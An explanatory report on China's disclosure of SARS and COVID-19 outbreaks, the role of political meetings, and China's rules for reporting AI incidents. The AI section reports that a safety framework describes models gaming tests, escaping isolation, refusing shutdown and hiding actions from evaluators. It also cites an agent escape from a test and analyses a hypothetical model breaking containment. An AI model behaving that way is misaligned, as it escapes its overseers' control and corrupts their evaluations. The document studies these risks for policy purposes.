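A month later, the NDCPA and the NHC issued surveillance measures that Dali Yang describes in detail. Hospitals must monitor unexplained diseases, groups of symptoms and the number of visits to fever clinics, and report anything abnormal. Disease-control staff also monitor public opinion and medicine sales online. Watching medicine sales makes sense given the panic buying in Heyuan in January 2003, but sales also rise with every bad flu season, so someone still has to decide which signals to take seriously.

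In January 2026, new regulations again tightened hospitals' duties to report new and unexplained diseases, according to GMT8 Press' *The National Health Commission issued new regulations to strengthen requirements for reporting* (2026). On 9 February, the government introduced rewards for the medical institutions and staff who first detect and report a major outbreak. An individual can receive up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) per outbreak and preference for professional honours. National officials will also commend regions that detect outbreaks early.

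Doctors previously gained nothing directly from filing a report, so the reward corrects a weakness. But the money is small compared with the risk to their careers, and local authorities pay it after provincial officials have decided who reported first. Hubei rewarded Zhang Jixian in 2020 only when honouring her would no longer embarrass anyone. The commendation for regions may matter more, because it gives local leaders something to gain from an early report.

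### Li's message under the current laws

In his message of 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang correctly warned of an outbreak but wrongly called it SARS. How current laws would treat him depends mainly on whom he told.

| Whom the doctor tells | Status under the 2025 laws | Explicit protection for an honest mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, a disease-control centre or a disease-control department | A legal duty | Yes |
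| Former classmates on WeChat | Not one of the reporting channels | No |
| The public, on social media | Not one of the reporting channels | No |

The hospital and Ai Fen, as the doctor handling the case, would have the strictest duty to report. She had a test report naming the SARS coronavirus. The law applies Class A rules to SARS, so they would have to report even a suspected case online within two hours, and unexplained pneumonia has the same deadline. The deadline would apply even though the laboratory had misidentified the virus.

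Li, who had only heard the news from a colleague, would have a more general duty under Article 48. Under that article, anyone who finds a suspected patient should tell a nearby disease-control centre, a hospital or a disease-control department. Legislators added the department in the last days before the vote so that the authorities could hear directly from the public.

If Li had telephoned one of these bodies and said "SARS", he would have been safe. Article 51 of the Infectious Diseases Law protects people from legal liability for reporting an outbreak that investigators then rule out, and Article 32 of the Response Law does the same for other health emergencies. Neither article mentions a report that is right about the outbreak but wrong about the virus, but it would be perverse to punish that more severely than a completely false alarm.

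His actual message went to a private group. Many of its members were doctors, but a chat among them is not a report to a hospital or a disease-control centre, so the draft law's immunity would probably not cover it. Yang and Li describe the immunity as protection for whistleblowers, which is accurate for people who report to the authorities, but he did not do so.

He would therefore have to rely on the limits of the rumour offences, which all remain in force. Both 2025 health laws allow a fine of up to 1,000 yuan for deliberately making up or spreading false information about an outbreak or health emergency, and criminal charges in more serious cases. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), a revision of the public-security law that police cited against Li, took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 29 still punishes deliberately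 spreading rumours or falsely reporting an epidemic with up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan.

A doctor who sent Li's message today could still get a call from the police. The doctor would have a good defence, because these offences require intent, but the old law also required intent and police reprimanded Li anyway. The revised public-security law still does not list the letter of reprimand among its penalties, so police would again have a doubtful legal basis for issuing one.

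A public post would be riskier in practice, since more people would see it and officials could more easily claim that it had caused disorder. The Infectious Diseases Law also requires disease-control departments to publish accurate information when they find "false or incomplete" reports in circulation. Legislators added this rule to stop false information and protect economic and social order. Promptly correcting a report is much better than sending police to visit the person who made it, but almost any early warning is incomplete, including an official one.

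Article 54 gives doctors like Li's classmates another way to learn of the danger. It requires disease-control departments to promptly inform local hospitals about an outbreak, and hospitals to tell the relevant staff. If Wuhan's authorities had done this, Li would have had little reason to warn his classmates. But this works only if the department and the hospital's managers are willing to pass the information on.

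### Notifying other countries

The reforms did less to improve the fourth step of disclosure, telling other governments. The articles on international work in the two 2025 laws only commit the state to supporting exchange and cooperation, and set no deadline for informing WHO. The deadline that applies to China is still the 24-hour rule in the International Health Regulations.

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. China took a large part in the negotiations. According to Dali Yang, it presented itself there as a defender of WHO's central role while insisting on state sovereignty. Adoption did not create a new duty for China to disclose outbreaks, because a treaty binds a government only once that government has formally joined and the treaty has entered into force. The agreement may still have influenced the timing of China's domestic laws.

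### Drills, outbreaks and a qualified yes

No outbreak has seriously tested the new rules yet. Guangdong had a large outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in July 2025, with 2,892 new local cases in one week. Foshan, the city of the first known SARS case, declared a third-level emergency. But the outbreak came weeks before the revised law took effect, and chikungunya is a known disease with an established diagnostic test. In mid-2026 China reported its first human case of H1N2v, a variant flu virus, but a local government would feel little pressure to hide a single case of a recognisable kind of flu.

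The other evidence comes from exercises. In 2024 the NDCPA asked local health authorities to give priority to clusters of pneumonia of unknown cause, and drills took place around the country. This scenario is more realistic than the imported viruses in the 2019 exercises, but officials still risk nothing by reporting a simulated outbreak.

Dali Yang gives a "qualified yes" when asked whether China would handle the next new disease better than it handled the outbreak in Wuhan. His answer is based on three changes. Several overlapping sources of data should make it harder for a warning sign to stay inside one hospital or city. Officials can act before they know the cause of a disease. The Response Law also gives them clearer duties to report and escalate.

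These reforms still operate inside the same political hierarchy. Party leadership is written into both laws and the NDCPA's own rules. That helps the state mobilise quickly once leaders decide a threat is serious, but it also ties medical judgement to what superiors want to hear. Local leaders keep their authority, their discretion and their reasons to contain bad news. Banning concealment does not remove the career risk of being the first to report a suspected outbreak that might turn out to be a false alarm.

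Yang's doubts about the reforms are better supported than the case for improvement, which rests on legal texts, new offices and drills. China had all of those in 2019 too. Yang compares the earlier reporting system to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, because officials praised the system for years and then bypassed it when it was needed. The new system should be harder to bypass, particularly if data reach Beijing automatically. Yang expects the improvement to show mainly in the middle and later phases of an outbreak, while the first uncertain days remain "the hardest test".

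## Whether the meetings caused the delays

Officials withheld information around political meetings in both 2003 and 2020, and there are four possible explanations. The meetings may have given officials a reason to keep quiet. Officials may have had reasons to hide bad news all year round. They may not have understood the disease, or may have had too few tests to find cases. Or Beijing may have told them to say nothing. The silence would start and end at different times under each explanation.

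| Explanation | When the silence should begin | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| The meetings | In the days before a session | Soon after the session closes |
| A standing incentive to hide bad news | When officials learn of the problem, in any month | When someone they do not control exposes it |
| Scientific uncertainty and scarce tests | When the disease appears | When laboratories know the cause and hospitals can test for it |
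| Instructions from Beijing | After the centre learns of the problem, in many places at once | When the centre changes its line, in many places at once |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a meeting could worsen an existing fear of bad news. The useful estimate is therefore how much longer officials kept quiet than they would have without a meeting.

### The evidence for the meetings

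In March 2003, Ministry of Health officials told the leaders of Beijing's hospitals, including military ones, to keep quiet about SARS to ensure stability during that month's political meetings. This is the best evidence that the meetings caused delays, because the officials gave the meetings as their reason. Most of the other evidence shows only that delays coincided with meetings.

Other dates from 2003 are also consistent with the meetings causing delays. Guangdong's leaders tolerated fairly open coverage of SARS for twelve days, but the province's propaganda bureau restored its ban on that coverage ten days before the NPC opened. The central government then banned all negative news on opening day. A fear of bad news that was equally strong all year would not explain why Guangdong's leaders changed their minds in late February, although the coverage had also become more critical by then.

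A meeting can also delay a response by keeping leaders busy. According to the Institute of Medicine volume, preparations for the NPC probably preoccupied the leadership so much that it issued no explicit directive on SARS until 2 April. But the volume also states that nobody knows what happened among the leaders in those weeks. The directive came about two weeks after the session closed, so being busy with the meeting can explain only part of the delay.

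For 2020, the main evidence is that Wuhan's published case count did not rise from the opening of the city sessions until the morning after the provincial sessions closed. The BMJ reported in 2020 that city and provincial authorities hid the full facts from Beijing because they feared the cancellation of a long-awaited political conference. That fear was realistic, since Sichuan and Yunnan postponed provincial sessions planned for early February once the epidemic was public, according to Li and colleagues. The NPC's Standing Committee then moved to postpone the national session, noting that a third of the 3,000 delegates were provincial and city officials with important leadership roles (Courthouse News, 2020). But nobody has published an order from Wuhan like the one Jiang Yanyong described in 2003, so the motive remains an inference.

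In an essay for China Media Project (2020), Qian Gang searched Hubei's newspapers for signs that delegates had discussed the outbreak. Four papers devoted 148 pages to the city and provincial sessions, mostly praising the achievements of 2019, and he found no mention of the epidemic in the proceedings. Yet the city's advisory body had two members from the health commission and 16 from health care, some of them from Wuhan Union Hospital, which was already treating patients. The Party secretary of Hubei's health commission sat in the provincial body. Wuhan's mayor called in his work report for a stronger system of epidemic control but did not mention the epidemic in his own city.

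The delegates' silence is weak evidence about the delay in reporting to Beijing, because delegates at these sessions rarely challenge the government about anything. Newspapers also carried some news of the disease during the sessions. Changjiang Daily, the city's Party newspaper, published the health commission's notice about viral pneumonia on 6 January, the day the sessions opened. On 10 January, it and other papers reported that investigators had found a new coronavirus. Wuhan's press was therefore freer to mention the disease than Guangdong's had been in the weeks around the 2003 NPC, though it repeated the commission's misleading figures.

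### Silence before and after the sessions

In 2003 the secrecy began long before the NPC met. Officials in Heyuan were denying an epidemic in early January, and the experts' report of 27 January was "top secret" more than five weeks before the session opened. Guangdong's government changed on 20 January, so the early denials may have had a local political motive. But the secrecy continued afterward, and no known testimony connects it to the change of government.

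Wuhan's officials also began restricting information before their sessions. The health commission banned unauthorised releases about treatment on 30 December, and according to Huang, censors started deleting phrases such as "Wuhan Unknown Pneumonia" the next day. This timing is only limited evidence that the meetings didn't cause the delays, because the city sessions were just a week away and Guangdong's propaganda bureau had acted ten days ahead of a session in 2003.

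The silence continued after the meetings ended, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that they caused it. Beijing's hospitals admitted their first SARS patient on 2 March 2003, and the government gave an honest count on 20 April, seven weeks later. The NPC was in session for only about two of those weeks, and the worst deception came in April, after it had closed.

Wuhan's officials also kept hiding information after the provincial sessions closed on 17 January. When Zhong Nanshan's team of experts toured the city's designated hospitals on 19 January, doctors answered their questions from a prepared script, according to Huang. Direct reporting did not resume until a week after the sessions closed, and Hubei's internal figures were still well above its public ones in February.

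A meeting may start a silence that then continues for other reasons. An official who hides cases because of a session can't report them afterward without admitting that he hid them, so he might keep waiting. If that happened in Beijing, the NPC contributed to the silence in April as well as in March. But Beijing's officials would have faced the same difficulty after a delay with any other cause, so the dates cannot show how much of April's silence came from the session.

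The Lunar New Year holiday is another possible explanation for the delays in 2020. It fell on 25 January, eight days after the provincial sessions closed, and officials had separate reasons to avoid spoiling it. Huang describes the leadership's approach that month as *nei jin wai song*, or "intense inside and relaxed outside". A wish to protect the holiday could explain Wuhan's tourism campaign and the Baibuting banquet at least as well as a wish to protect the sessions. In 2003 the holiday was over well before March, so it cannot explain why ministry officials silenced Beijing's hospitals.

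A constant incentive to hide bad news fits these dates better than the meetings do. In both outbreaks, officials began restricting information soon after they learned of the disease and became more open only after people outside their control exposed them. Officials in countries without the two sessions feel similar pressures. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists from 19 countries and territories and interviewed 16 of them. Half of those surveyed said a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting. Fear of economic and reputational damage also held reports back. Only one respondent worked in China, and all had volunteered to take part, so the survey cannot show how strong these fears are there.

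This explanation is hard to test against the dates because it predicts silence in every month. It also does not account for the sudden changes, such as the Guangdong ban of 23 February 2003 or the five days in January 2020 when Wuhan's health commission published nothing.

### Uncertainty and scarce tests

If ignorance was the main reason for the delays, faster science should have led officials to speak sooner in 2020 than in 2003. According to Huang, identifying the virus took more than four months for SARS but less than two weeks for COVID-19. Wuhan made a public statement on 31 December, four days after Zhang Jixian first reported her patients. Guangdong did not hold a press conference about SARS until 11 February 2003, though health workers had noticed the disease in mid-December. But a leak forced Wuhan's statement, so better science was not the only reason it came sooner.

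A shortage of tests could also explain part of the freeze in the case count, since Wuhan began confirming new cases as soon as test kits reached Hubei on 16 January, while the provincial sessions were still going on. The commission announced those cases early on 18 January rather than on the day the sessions closed. In this part of the record, the meetings could explain about one day of delay that the test shortage can't.

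Even without test kits, the commission could have published an update between 6 and 10 January, if only to say that laboratories were still working. It could also have reported the more than 100 suspected patients whom, by one doctor's account, the visiting experts wanted it to announce on 11 January. If officials were honestly uncertain whether the virus spread between people, they should have said so. Instead they said that there was no clear evidence that it did and that no medical staff were ill.

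Officials sometimes made less reassuring statements while the provincial sessions were under way. The Congressional Research Service records that on 13 and 14 January, an NHC official told visitors from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan that limited spread between people "cannot be excluded". The Wuhan commission said much the same in public on 15 January. If the sessions had been the main reason for reassuring the public, both statements should have come after the sessions ended on 17 January.

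Much of the confusion about SARS in January and February 2003 arose because doctors did not know its cause or how easily it spread. That does not explain the low count in April, when the health minister announced 12 patients in all of Beijing while staff at a single army hospital there knew of 60.

### Instructions from Beijing

Orders from the centre should delay reporting in many places at the same time, and the record from January 2020 fits that pattern. No mainland Chinese city except Wuhan reported a case until 19 January, although Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong already had patients. Huang cites a University of Hong Kong study that found 71 infected people had arrived in Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen between 1 and 17 January. Some people in China joked that this was a "patriotic virus" because it seemed to infect only foreigners once it left Wuhan.

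Wuhan's sessions cannot explain why five other cities reported nothing. Those cities may have stayed silent because of their own provinces' sessions, since most provinces held them that January. A shortage of tests or a national rule on confirming cases could also have kept them from reporting. The way the silence ended is clearer evidence of the central government's role. On 20 January Xi Jinping ordered officials to release information promptly, and the next day the NHC began publishing daily national figures.

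Orders from the central authorities also matter for 2003, since they banned negative news nationwide in March and the leadership allowed open coverage in April. Guangdong officials needed no new order to keep the outbreak secret in January, because a national rule already made an unannounced epidemic a state secret.

The central government cannot have ordered the earliest concealment in Wuhan, because national officials did not yet know about the outbreak. The city also seems to have set the narrow case criteria itself. When the central government did give orders, it may have had the meetings in mind. Its ban of 5 March 2003 is evidence for both central orders and the meetings as causes of delay, because the government issued it on the day a session opened.

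### Mines, smog and share prices

Two outbreaks are too few to separate these causes, but every province has political meetings and smaller kinds of bad news every year. Researchers have used these more frequent events to measure what changes around the meetings. Some found that officials hid problems, while others found that officials briefly reduced them.

Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013), in *The impact of political cycle*, studied monthly coal-mine accidents in China's provinces from 2000 to 2010. After allowing for other patterns over time, they found significantly fewer accidents and deaths in months when a province held its two sessions than in other months. The effect was larger in provinces with more media exposure, and in those where the vice-governor responsible for safety might soon get another term.

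The fall was probably real, if temporary, although mine owners and officials could produce the same pattern by hiding accidents, and China's official mining figures often leave out subcontracted workers. Nie and colleagues concluded that the fall seemed to come from limits on production rather than from better safety, and a mine that digs less coal has fewer accidents. The result for media exposure also suggests a real reduction, because officials have more reason to prevent an accident where they cannot easily keep it out of the news.

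Air pollution follows a similar pattern. Shi, Shi and Guo (2020), in *Political Blue Sky*, used daily readings from 319 cities between November 2013 and June 2018 and found that the air quality index, on which a higher number means dirtier air, was about 4.5 percent lower during local two sessions than at other times. The improvement came mainly from lower levels of sulphur dioxide and fine and coarse particles, which make air visibly dirty. Nitrogen dioxide and ozone, which people cannot see, did not fall significantly. Pollution rose sharply after the sessions. BIV's *How China’s quick blue-sky fixes make pollution worse* describes a study of short clean-air campaigns which found that the air was often worse afterwards than before.

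A foreign monitor in Beijing recorded the same kind of change as the local readings, which officials might have tampered with. During the national sessions of 2017, factories around the capital closed and the index mostly stayed below 100. According to South China Morning Post's *Smog returns to Beijing as China’s big political gala ends*, the US Embassy's reading then rose from around 50 to above 150 within a day as the meetings ended. A change in the weather could also cause such a rise, so it supports the larger study but is weak evidence on its own. Officials also cannot always ensure clean air during the meetings. Dialogue Earth reports that another year's national sessions were the most polluted in at least a decade because of industrial emissions and unfavourable weather.

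Official figures can also hide a political cycle. *Rethinking Local Governance and Accountability* compares local pollution statistics with satellite measurements. After the government began setting standards for fine particles, the satellites still showed pollution rising and falling with local politics, but the official statistics showed much smaller swings. This is better evidence of concealment than a fall in pollution during a meeting, because it compares what officials reported with an outside measurement.

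The clearest evidence that officials delay bad news for political events comes from the stock market. *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (Piotroski, Wong and Zhang, 2015) studied Chinese listed companies from 1993 to 2011, around the Party's national congresses and the promotions of senior provincial politicians. A company's share price should fall gradually if it releases bad news as it happens, but hold steady and then crash if it saves the news up.

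Deng, Jiang and Young (2017), in *Short Selling and Politically Motivated Negative Information Hoarding*, use a similar method and give the formula. They first remove the part of each day's return that the whole market explains, leaving a remainder ε. Over n trading days, the crash score is:

−[n(n − 1)^(3/2) × Σε³] ÷ [(n − 1)(n − 2) × (Σε²)^(3/2)]

Cubing each remainder keeps its sign and gives large moves much more weight, so one sudden crash raises the score more than many small falls that add up to the same loss. The researchers calculate one score for the meeting and the three months before it, and another for the three months after it. A higher score in the second period suggests that companies had been holding back bad news.

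Piotroski and colleagues found fewer share price crashes before the political events and more after them. The effect was strongest in the three months before an event, among politically connected companies, and in provinces where factions and cronyism dominated politics. Newspapers also published significantly fewer articles about the affected companies before the events, which suggests that information was being held back, although government help could also keep a company's share price up before a congress without anyone hiding anything.

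These results apply only loosely to the two sessions. The study period contained just three Party congresses, and each matters far more than a city's yearly session. Deng and colleagues included the annual national sessions, using data from 2002 to 2014. In 2010, regulators began letting investors bet against certain shares, which rewards anyone who uncovers bad news. The companies affected then held back less bad news around the meetings than similar companies whose shares investors could not yet bet against. The change was larger around Party congresses than around the two sessions, which would make sense if companies had been hiding more before the bigger event. Chinese companies must publish their annual reports by the end of April, so some bad news would come out soon after the March sessions anyway.

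None of these studies measured disease reporting, but together they make it more plausible that the meetings influenced it. Officials change their behaviour for local sessions, and both they and the companies they influence delay bad news around major political events. How officials respond to this pressure probably depends on the problem. They can prevent mining deaths during a session by closing the mine for a week, but they can't stop an epidemic that way. The quickest way to report no new cases is to stop counting them, so the same pressure that leads officials to reduce air pollution for a week could lead them to conceal an outbreak.

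### The two outbreaks compared

The table separates the main things that officials withheld, because different people withheld them and different events brought them out.

| Outbreak | Who withheld what | From whom | For how long | What broke the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Guangdong | Provincial and ministry officials withheld the outbreak itself | The public | About 40 days, from the experts' diagnosis on 2 January to 11 February 2003 | Text messages among residents |
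| SARS, Beijing | Army hospitals, the city and the ministry withheld the number of patients | Variously the ministry, the Party's leaders, WHO and the public | 49 days, from 2 March to 20 April 2003 | Jiang Yanyong's letter, pressure from WHO and an inspection by the central government |
| COVID-19, Wuhan and Hubei | City and provincial officials withheld cases and staff infections | The NHC, visiting experts and the public | About three weeks, to 20 January 2020 | The visit by Zhong Nanshan's team |
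| COVID-19, national laboratories | The NHC and state institutes withheld the genome | Other countries | Six to nine days, to 11 January 2020 | Zhang Yongzhen's team, which published without permission |
| COVID-19, national warning | The NHC withheld its preparations for a pandemic | The public | Six days, from 14 to 20 January 2020 | Zhong's television interview and Xi's public order |

The end of a meeting did not bring full disclosure in any of these episodes. Wuhan's reported case count began to rise the morning after the provincial sessions closed, but the city did not admit that medical staff were infected until Zhong's team had found out. The delays were shorter in 2020 than in 2003, which could reflect faster science and better surveillance as well as the lower political stakes of the January 2020 sessions.

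In 2003 the approaching NPC session probably ended Guangdong's brief openness and kept Beijing's hospitals quiet in March. If so, the session caused up to about three weeks of the silence, from 23 February to mid-March, and perhaps some of what followed. In Wuhan the sessions lasted 12 days, so they could have directly delayed disclosure by roughly 12 days at most. They more likely added a few days to a week, because Hubei had no test kits until 16 January and the NHC had already banned laboratories from publishing.

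These are rough estimates, and the one for Wuhan is less certain because no testimony connects the missing updates to the sessions. Even a few days' delay mattered in Wuhan because infections were growing so quickly. But if no session had been due in either year, officials would probably still have hidden the scale of SARS in Beijing for several weeks, and officials in Wuhan would probably still have played down the new disease for at least a week or two.

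## China's rules for reporting AI incidents

Since 2025, Chinese hospitals have had to report unexplained diseases online within two hours, but companies that lose control of an AI system have no equally direct duty to report it. They mainly have to follow general cybersecurity rules, which apply to an AI failure only if it harms networks, data or the services that depend on them. The official documents that discuss loss of control over AI are mostly advisory.

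### AI on the list of national emergencies

In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take its inclusion as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering the possibility of AI disasters as destructive as natural ones. One entry is limited evidence for this, but other official statements support it. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

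The Five-Year Plan published at the March 2026 two sessions uses very similar words, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The only specific dangers the plan lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

These statements set priorities, but the reporting deadlines come from measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in September 2025. The measures took effect that November.

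### Four hours for most companies

The measures apply to every "network operator" in China, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which includes practically any AI developer. An operator that becomes aware of an incident has to grade it as general, relatively major, major or particularly major. Operators don't have to report general incidents. For the other three grades, the reporting deadline depends on who the operator is, according to CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* and Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025).

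| Operator | Reports first to | Deadline | Next step for major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Its supervising department and the police | 1 hour | National regulators hear within 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | The national CAC hears within 1 hour |
| Everyone else, including most AI companies | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The national CAC hears within 1 hour |

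News of a major incident at a private AI company should therefore reach Beijing within five hours of the company noticing it. A report of a relatively major incident may go no further than the province. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the one-hour relay applies only to the two higher grades of incident, but in CBL Translations' English version of the rules, provincial offices pass on every report.

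Woo and Chen (2026), in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, list the thresholds that matter most to ordinary companies. An incident is at least relatively major if it does any of the following:

- disrupts water, power, transport or other essential services for more than 100,000 people, or for over 30 percent of a prefecture's population
- exposes the personal information of more than a million people
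- leaks important data in a way that seriously threatens national security and social stability
- causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000)

The top grade starts much higher, for example at a leak affecting 100 million people or a disruption of transport and utilities affecting more than 10 million. According to Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules*, the same grade covers an attack that leaves illegal or harmful content on the homepage of a major state news site for six hours. None of these thresholds depends on whether an AI system acted outside its operators' control.

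The first report has to describe the incident, its effects and the response so far. If the company does not yet know the cause, it can send the basic facts first and add the rest within 24 hours, according to CBL Translations, or 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The company must also submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

Late, false or missing reports can bring heavier penalties if they lead to serious harm, and the measures also hold officials accountable for failing to pass reports on. For the worst violations, the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for an individual. A company that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none.

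### The AI-specific documents

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, adopted an emergency response guide for generative AI services on 15 September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note that the types come from a 2023 standard for cybersecurity incidents in general, though the guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. The guide also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of what users type into a model and what the model produces.

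Under the guide, companies should prepare response plans, form an incident team and hold drills, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. They should report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately, and less serious ones through routine reporting. If Level 1 is the most serious, as is usual in Chinese emergency grading, this threshold matches the one in the CAC's measures. But the guide is only a recommendation, so ignoring it would not in itself break the law.

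The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI gives companies very little to comply with. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, tells Japanese companies in China that the article is a statement of principle and creates no direct legal duty for them.

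TC260 also publishes a broader safety framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes models that exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. It also mentions models that refused to shut down and others that hid their actions from evaluators. One of its principles is to promote a system of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response for such cases, which suggests that TC260 does not consider the existing system complete.

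The framework is not binding either. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in a state television interview that regulators could still use it as a standard when judging a company (republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, "AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again", 2026). A developer might therefore follow it to stay on good terms with the CAC. This pressure is better at getting companies to adopt visible practices, such as having an emergency plan, than at getting them to report a failed test that no regulator knows about.

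In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks.

### A model that breaks out of a test

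Suppose a private Chinese company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model on an isolated network. At 2 a.m. the model finds a flaw in the isolation and gets into another Chinese organisation's computers. Staff notice at 9 a.m. A similar incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The rules for generative AI probably do not apply, because the model is not yet a service. The Interim Measures of 2023, China's main regulation on generative AI, cover services offered to the public. They require a security assessment and registration before release if a service could influence public opinion. TC260's emergency guide helps service providers carry out those measures. A company that already runs a chatbot might follow the guide anyway, but these documents do not clearly require it to report the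 failure of a model that only its own staff can use.

The CAC's incident measures don't distinguish between released and unreleased models. An incident must cause harm to be reportable, so whether a model's escape qualifies could depend on what the model did next.

| What the model does in the outside systems | Probable grade | Who has to know, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Looks around but damages and copies nothing | General, or not an incident at all | Nobody, under the incident measures |
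| Copies the personal records of 1.2 million customers | Relatively major | The provincial cyberspace office, by 1 p.m. |
| Cuts off power to 11 million people | Particularly major | The provincial office by 1 p.m. and the national CAC by 2 p.m. |

The first row is the most worrying for AI safety. A model that defeats its containment and enters someone else's network has shown a dangerous ability, even if it does no damage. The company could fix the flaw, record the event internally and carry on without missing any deadline under the measures. It would have to tell the police at once if it suspected a crime. Breaking into a computer system can be a crime, but the company might argue that nobody intended the break-in.

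The deadlines in the other two rows apply only if the testing company has to report, and the measures do not specify who must report when one operator's system damages another's. In the blackout, the power company would have its own duty to report, with a shorter deadline. If it noticed the failure at 2 a.m., national regulators should know by 3.30 a.m., more than ten hours before the AI company's report has to reach them. But they would learn of a power cut and might not know that an AI model had caused it.

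The time limit also starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, which in this example takes seven hours. A model that hides its actions from its evaluators could make that delay much longer.

The measures do not require the company or the CAC to tell the public in any of these cases, although a leak of customer records would also fall under the law on personal information. They also do not mention telling other countries, and no AI treaty requires governments to report incidents as they must report outbreaks to WHO.

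The rules may not cover intrusions abroad. They define an incident by its harm to "the nation, the society, or the economy", which presumably means China's. Inside Privacy interprets the measures as limited to incidents within China's borders. Under that interpretation, China might not require a report if a Chinese model broke into a foreign company's servers, even though another government would obviously want to know about it.

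### Secret programs, employees and unpublished reports

Under Section 13 of the measures, incidents that involve state secrets follow separate rules set by the relevant agency. An incident involving a model built for the military or the intelligence services would probably fall under that section. The measures do not specify how quickly such an incident must be reported or whether the CAC must be told.

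The measures encourage individuals to report serious incidents, and the CAC runs a hotline, 12387, for this. But the measures do not guarantee confidentiality or forbid employers to dismiss employees who call. The lighter penalties for prompt reporting are meant for the company and the people responsible for the incident, so they do not protect an engineer who goes to the regulator against a manager's wishes. The 2025 disease law at least protects people from liability for reports that turn out to be false alarms.

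An outside inspector could make up for some of this, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 Focuses On"), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described Framework 3.0 as combining companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, an official from a CAC technical centre said China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

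The measures also do not require the CAC to publish the reports it receives, even as anonymous totals. In the same state television report, which 央广网 republished, a representative of a cybersecurity industry association said that industry bodies could pass incident notices and lessons to client organisations and security firms. That would help companies defend themselves, but independent researchers and the public still could not tell whether escapes from tests were rare or routine.

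Some of these gaps may close. Chinese officials have announced plans for safety standards covering development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises press reports from November. Those reports give no text or start date. A comprehensive AI law did not look imminent in March, when the NPC Standing Committee promised in its work report only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. In a commentary on the OpenAI escape for the state news agency Xinhua, *随笔丨从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道*, 孙 (2026) called for more attention to what happens before release, arguing that developers should build warning and emergency response into the whole research process.

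### Deadlines in California, New York and the European Union

China's deadline is the shortest in the table, which draws on Zhang and colleagues for the American and European rules.

| Rules | Deadline | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's incident measures | 4 hours for most companies | Harm above set thresholds | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since January 2026 |
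| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A safety incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach | As above |

China's deadline is shorter, but its system is not stricter overall. Lawmakers in California and New York wrote their rules for large AI developers and named loss of control as a danger. California's 24-hour rule applies to a risk of injury, so a developer may have to report before anyone is hurt, whereas China's thresholds are mostly based on damage already done.

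The harmless escape in the first row of the earlier table might not trigger California's 24-hour deadline either, since nobody would be in immediate physical danger. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do when a model has them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China adopt a similar requirement.

The EU Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. China's measures say only that a company that reports on time may be treated more leniently, so the regulator decides whether to be lenient after the company has already reported the incident.

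### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese AI companies have promised to test their models but rarely publish the results. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix risks promptly. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

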